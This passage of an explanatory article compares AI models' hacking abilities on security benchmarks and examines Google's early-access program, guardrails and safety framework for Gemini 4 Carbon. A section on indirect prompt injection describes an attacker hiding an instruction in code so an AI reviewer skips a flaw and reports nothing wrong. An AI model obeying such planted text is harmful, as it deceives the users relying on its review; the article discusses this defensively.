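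Twelve successes in a row don't mean the model would always succeed. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20. Even so, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is very large. The institute also noticed that both versions of Astra formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

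The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The network had automatic defenses but no security team watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

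A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no login details, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that Astra can take over a network from the inside than that it can get in from the outside. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version.

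It said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, specifically the condition about planning and carrying out a whole attack. This is useful outside evidence because OpenAI rated its own model.

The institute has published no result for Carbon, though it expects to test other companies' models. Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym is a poor guide to the result, since exploiting a known flaw is only one part of getting through a network. A range would also be a good test of Google's claim that Carbon can work on a problem for days, since GPT-6 Astra's typical run lasted almost two days.

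### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview to the public and offered it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. Cheng and colleagues say the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

The ExploitBench results support that concern. Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, by Cheng and colleagues' count. That is three more than in the main results, because they include runs in which the harness encouraged the model to keep trying or warned it to finish. For one flaw, public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee and another researcher had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

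Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on SCONE-bench, its own benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The test used copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. The model exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best Claude model. Anthropic compared it only with other Claude models, so the result doesn't help rank it against Google's or OpenAI's models.

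Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and also led on ExploitGym. But on the AI Security Institute's most difficult set of individual hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reported. On The Last Ones, each completed 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six, and became the first model to complete a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

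Carbon's 12-point lead over Astra on ExploitGym is good evidence that it is better at that kind of task, but the lead might not hold on other security tests. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, for example, are far apart on one security test and level on another.

In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of the security tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than that estimate predicted.

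ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from a known flaw, so Mythos Preview's results on them show how well it exploits flaws, not how well it finds them. For the same reason, Carbon's ExploitGym score isn't evidence that the model will find many more flaws than its rivals.

### CyberGym

CyberGym is the main security benchmark that Google used for its earlier models but left out of Carbon's table. *CyberGym* (2025) draws on OSS-Fuzz for 1,507 flaws, across 188 projects, that developers have already fixed. A model succeeds if it writes an input that reproduces the flaw by crashing the program, which is well short of a working exploit.

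Google used CyberGym to present Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July 2026, and its successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber, narrowly beat Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the test in September. Google has not published a CyberGym score for Carbon or explained why it left the test out. It may have done so because the leading models already had similar scores, and SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym gave it a better chance to show a difference, or because Carbon did not beat the smaller and cheaper 3.8 Flash Cyber. No public evidence favors either explanation.

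If Google used the standard version of ExploitGym, Carbon has been tested indirectly on some of the flaws in CyberGym. Wang and colleagues took most of ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs from CyberGym and the rest from OSV, Google's public vulnerability database. In those tasks, the model starts with the kind of crash it must produce in CyberGym.

Popa and Flynn wrote that Google uses OSV and the OSS-Fuzz results to help select real vulnerabilities for training its models. They were describing 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Google has not said whether it trained Carbon the same way or kept benchmark tasks out of the training data. If it used the same material for Carbon, the training data could have included some of the flaws behind 58% of ExploitGym.

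That would help less than it might seem, because other companies can also train on public records of these flaws, and a record of a crash and its fix doesn't contain an exploit. Google could settle the matter by reporting Carbon's score on flaws disclosed after its training ended, as OpenAI did for Astra.

### Has anyone tested Carbon independently?

No outside group appears to have published a security test of Carbon. Artificial Analysis has tested the model independently, but its Intelligence Index measures general ability. Wiz reported a favorable result for web security, but Google owns Wiz.

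Outside testers have had little time with Carbon, which Google opened to the public only on 10 November. The public version has guardrails, so anyone who tests it without Google's help will measure its refusals together with its skill.

Axios reported that Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI have been developing new benchmarks for offensive security. Irregular's FrontierCyber would be an especially useful test because Astra left 140 of its 226 challenges unsolved, so a better model could score much higher.

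Google would need to give testers a version of Carbon without guardrails. OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without guardrails, which the institute tested from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model four days later.

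## Who can use these abilities, and what safeguards did Google describe?

Paying customers have been able to use Carbon since 10 November 2026, but with guardrails that Google switched off for the security benchmarks. Google published a long safety report on Argon but doesn't appear to have published one on Carbon.

### A head start of 13 days

Google began giving Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders in the week of 28 October. It planned to add more partners gradually through the Fairwind Program, then open the model to everyone else. Pogorelec reported that Google would use the early stages to gather feedback and refine its safeguards. *Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger*, a German news report (Cornelißen, 2026), says Google also takes part in voluntary US government testing of new models before release. Google set no date for the wider release and didn't say how many partners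 would get Carbon before then.

The wait lasted 13 days. Developers and businesses now pay an introductory price of $2 per million tokens that Carbon reads and $10 per million that it writes. Both prices will later double. At the introductory price, a job that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs $300. Few attackers would find that too expensive, so Google has to rely on guardrails to stop them.

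Google released Argon in the same way, and its defenders also had 13 days, from 30 September to 13 October. They received the model without guardrails, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. It is unclear whether Carbon's first users did too.

Some defenders had much longer with Argon. Cornelißen reported that Wiz used it to find a group of vulnerabilities called php2shell on 19 August, 55 days before the general release. Google owns Wiz, so an ordinary partner may not have had the model that early.

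### Who can join the Fairwind Program?

Fairwind is for organizations whose failure would affect many other people. Flynn named three groups that would get access first: governments and their cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and large technology platforms. The program had more than 650 partners at launch.

Not all partners get the same tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the scheme's official page, promises a "set" of partners exclusive access to Google's specialized cyber models. These partners can run the models in CodeMender, so they don't need to build their own harness. The page doesn't mention Carbon by name, and Fairwind partners didn't necessarily get early access to it.

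Partners may use the models for work that would be dangerous in the wrong hands if it is for defense or academic research. Examples include simulating an attack with the owner's permission, analyzing malware, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). Google cannot easily check whether an ordinary user who asks for the same help is a criminal.

Google therefore first checks each applicant organization's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and may not share or resell it. They must track how employees use the model and require a login method that resists phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords.

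Organizations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those that aren't Cloud customers to its getting-started guide. This requirement gives Google a commercial reason to run the program as well as a security one. It also makes the program less useful to a hospital or government agency that keeps its systems with another provider.

### What does the public version refuse?

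Google hasn't published a clear list of the security requests that the public version of Carbon refuses. It reserves simulated attacks and malware analysis for vetted partners, so the public version's guardrails are likely to restrict that kind of work. They are less likely to block a request to patch a known flaw.

Many requests are hard to classify. Suppose the programmer of the swimming pool's ticket machine asks Carbon whether anyone could use the cancel button to swim for free. A swimmer who wants to cheat could ask the same question and may get a working exploit from the answer. But if Carbon refuses to answer, the programmer may leave the flaw in place.

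According to Pogorelec, Carbon builds on Argon's safeguards, which include safety training, real-time defenses against misuse, and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. Monitoring after launch can catch a pattern that no single request reveals, such as one account asking for exploits against many unrelated companies.

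Google doesn't appear to have published any security benchmark score for Carbon with guardrails on. If the guardrails cut Carbon's ExploitGym score to nearly zero, they would be blocking most requests for exploits, including those from honest defenders. If the score barely changed, paying customers would have almost the full ability that Google tested.

One score wouldn't be enough to evaluate a safeguard, because it can fail in two ways. It can miss a harmful request that someone makes openly, or it can detect the request but fail to stop a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around guardrails. Google's report on Argon has separate cybersecurity sections on the coverage of its safeguards and their resistance to jailbreaks. Comparable results for Carbon would help outsiders judge the public version, especially if they also included how often it refuses legitimate requests.

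### Hostile instructions in the code

Carbon also needs protection from malicious material it may read while working for an honest user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or program, hoping an AI agent will follow them. For example, an attacker could add a comment to the ticket machine's code with an instruction for any AI reviewer to skip the cancel rule. An agent that obeyed would report that it had found nothing wrong.

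Security agents are especially exposed to this because they spend much of their time reading strangers' code. They may also have permission to change programs or run commands, so an attacker who redirects one could do more than hide a flaw.

No attack succeeded against Carbon on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from Gray Swan, an AI security company, while 0.7% succeeded against Argon. Both results are good, but the published figures don't include the number of attacks, which determines how meaningful the difference is. If there were 143 attacks, Argon's 0.7% would be a single failure, and a model with the same weakness would have about a 37% chance of resisting all 143, so Carbon's perfect result could easily be luck. If there were 1,000 attacks, the chance of resisting them all would be less than one in 1,000.

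A perfect score also doesn't mean Carbon is immune. Even after 1,000 failed attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, and an agent that reads thousands of files a day gives attackers many chances. Attackers can also study the model and invent methods that the benchmark doesn't include. Cornelißen advised developers to keep other protections around their agents. A sensible one is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, which limits the damage if an attack succeeds.

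### When is a model too dangerous to release without safeguards?

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles abilities that could cause severe harm. Version 3.1, published in April, has one critical capability level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it would help attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

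Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of carrying out an attack that would cost $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model raised the chance to 3%, the expected harm would rise to $300 million a year, an increase of $200 million, even if no attack had happened yet.

Those numbers are invented, and Google's definition includes no sum of money or benchmark score. Carbon's ExploitGym result alone therefore can't show whether the model has reached the level. Google would also have to estimate who might misuse the model, which attacks they could carry out and how much the model would help them.

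The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, explains why such thresholds are hard to set. New vulnerabilities keep appearing while developers fix old ones, and an ability that seems advanced today may become a normal part of defense.

Google runs early-warning tests that measure how close a model is to the critical level. It also sets an alert threshold to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it decides that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. That decision requires approval from Google's internal governance body and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the release is acceptable.

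The framework also covers theft of a model's weights, since anyone who obtained them might be able to remove the model's safeguards. Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend the strictest level of security for cyber models, partly because defenders can use AI to automate their own work.

When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google may consider what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's model probably adds little risk. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every company used it, the weakest safeguards on the market could become the standard.

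### Did Google assess Carbon?

Google's October report on Argon has about seven pages on cybersecurity, including an assessment against the critical level and a section on independent testing. Argon reportedly solved all 12 simulated attacks, and Google reportedly could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. That is weaker than a finding that it had, but it is still a good reason to apply the safeguards. OpenAI used similar words about GPT-6 Astra before rating it "Critical".

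If Argon did solve all 12, those attacks were too easy to show where its limits lie or how much more dangerous Carbon is.

Google doesn't appear to have published an equivalent assessment of Carbon. When it opened Argon to the public, it published a separate safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google DeepMind's list of Gemini 4 announcements includes that post but no safety post for Carbon. Google may have assessed Carbon privately.

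This would fit a policy that a Google spokesperson described to Fortune in 2025, under which the company would publish its fuller safety reports "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, warned that Google might then stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Google hasn't described Carbon as an adapted version of Argon, but the concern applies to any stronger model that relies on an older model's report.

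Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For a later version, Google has to repeat the assessment only if the model is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. The framework exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google might have used this exemption for Carbon's first 13 days, but it would be hard to apply to the public release.

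Carbon probably meets the condition about capability, since it produced about 30% more exploits than Argon on ExploitGym. The other condition is harder to judge. If Google had already treated Argon as possibly at the critical level, its case for release would have depended mainly on safeguards, which might work equally well on Carbon. But a stronger model gives an attacker more help when a safeguard fails, so the same failure rate could lead to more harm. A short public assessment of Carbon could have explained how Google weighed this.

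### Does early access help defenders?

Flynn argues that early access through Fairwind gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the same abilities. Wiz's work with Argon is the best example so far, because Wiz found the php2shell flaws almost two months before the public could use the model.

The thirteen-day head start is much shorter, and a partner fixing flaws by hand might still have been writing patches when Carbon went on sale. Patches also protect nobody until people install them. The head start is more useful if CodeMender is as fast and reliable as Google claims.

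Early access also favors large organizations, while a small hospital or town water company may have weaker defenses and nobody to run an AI agent. Flynn pointed to two forms of support, which are useful but don't provide early access to Google's strongest model. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models, and Google's charitable arm has spent $36 million on 35 cyber clinics in the United States. The clinics give free help to more than 1,250 hospitals, public school districts and local utilities.

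OpenAI argues that no single type of safeguard, including vetted access, is enough, and wants several layers of protection. Google's approach is broadly consistent with this, since it combines vetting with guardrails and monitoring. For Carbon, vetting controlled access to the model itself for less than two weeks, and guardrails and monitoring now have to provide most of the protection.

A competitor can also shorten a head start by releasing an equally capable model with weak safeguards, since attackers could use that model instead of waiting for Google's. Google acknowledges in its framework that some protections lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them.

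Google could show whether Carbon's 13 days were worthwhile by publishing how many serious flaws its partners found in that time and how many they fixed before 10 November.
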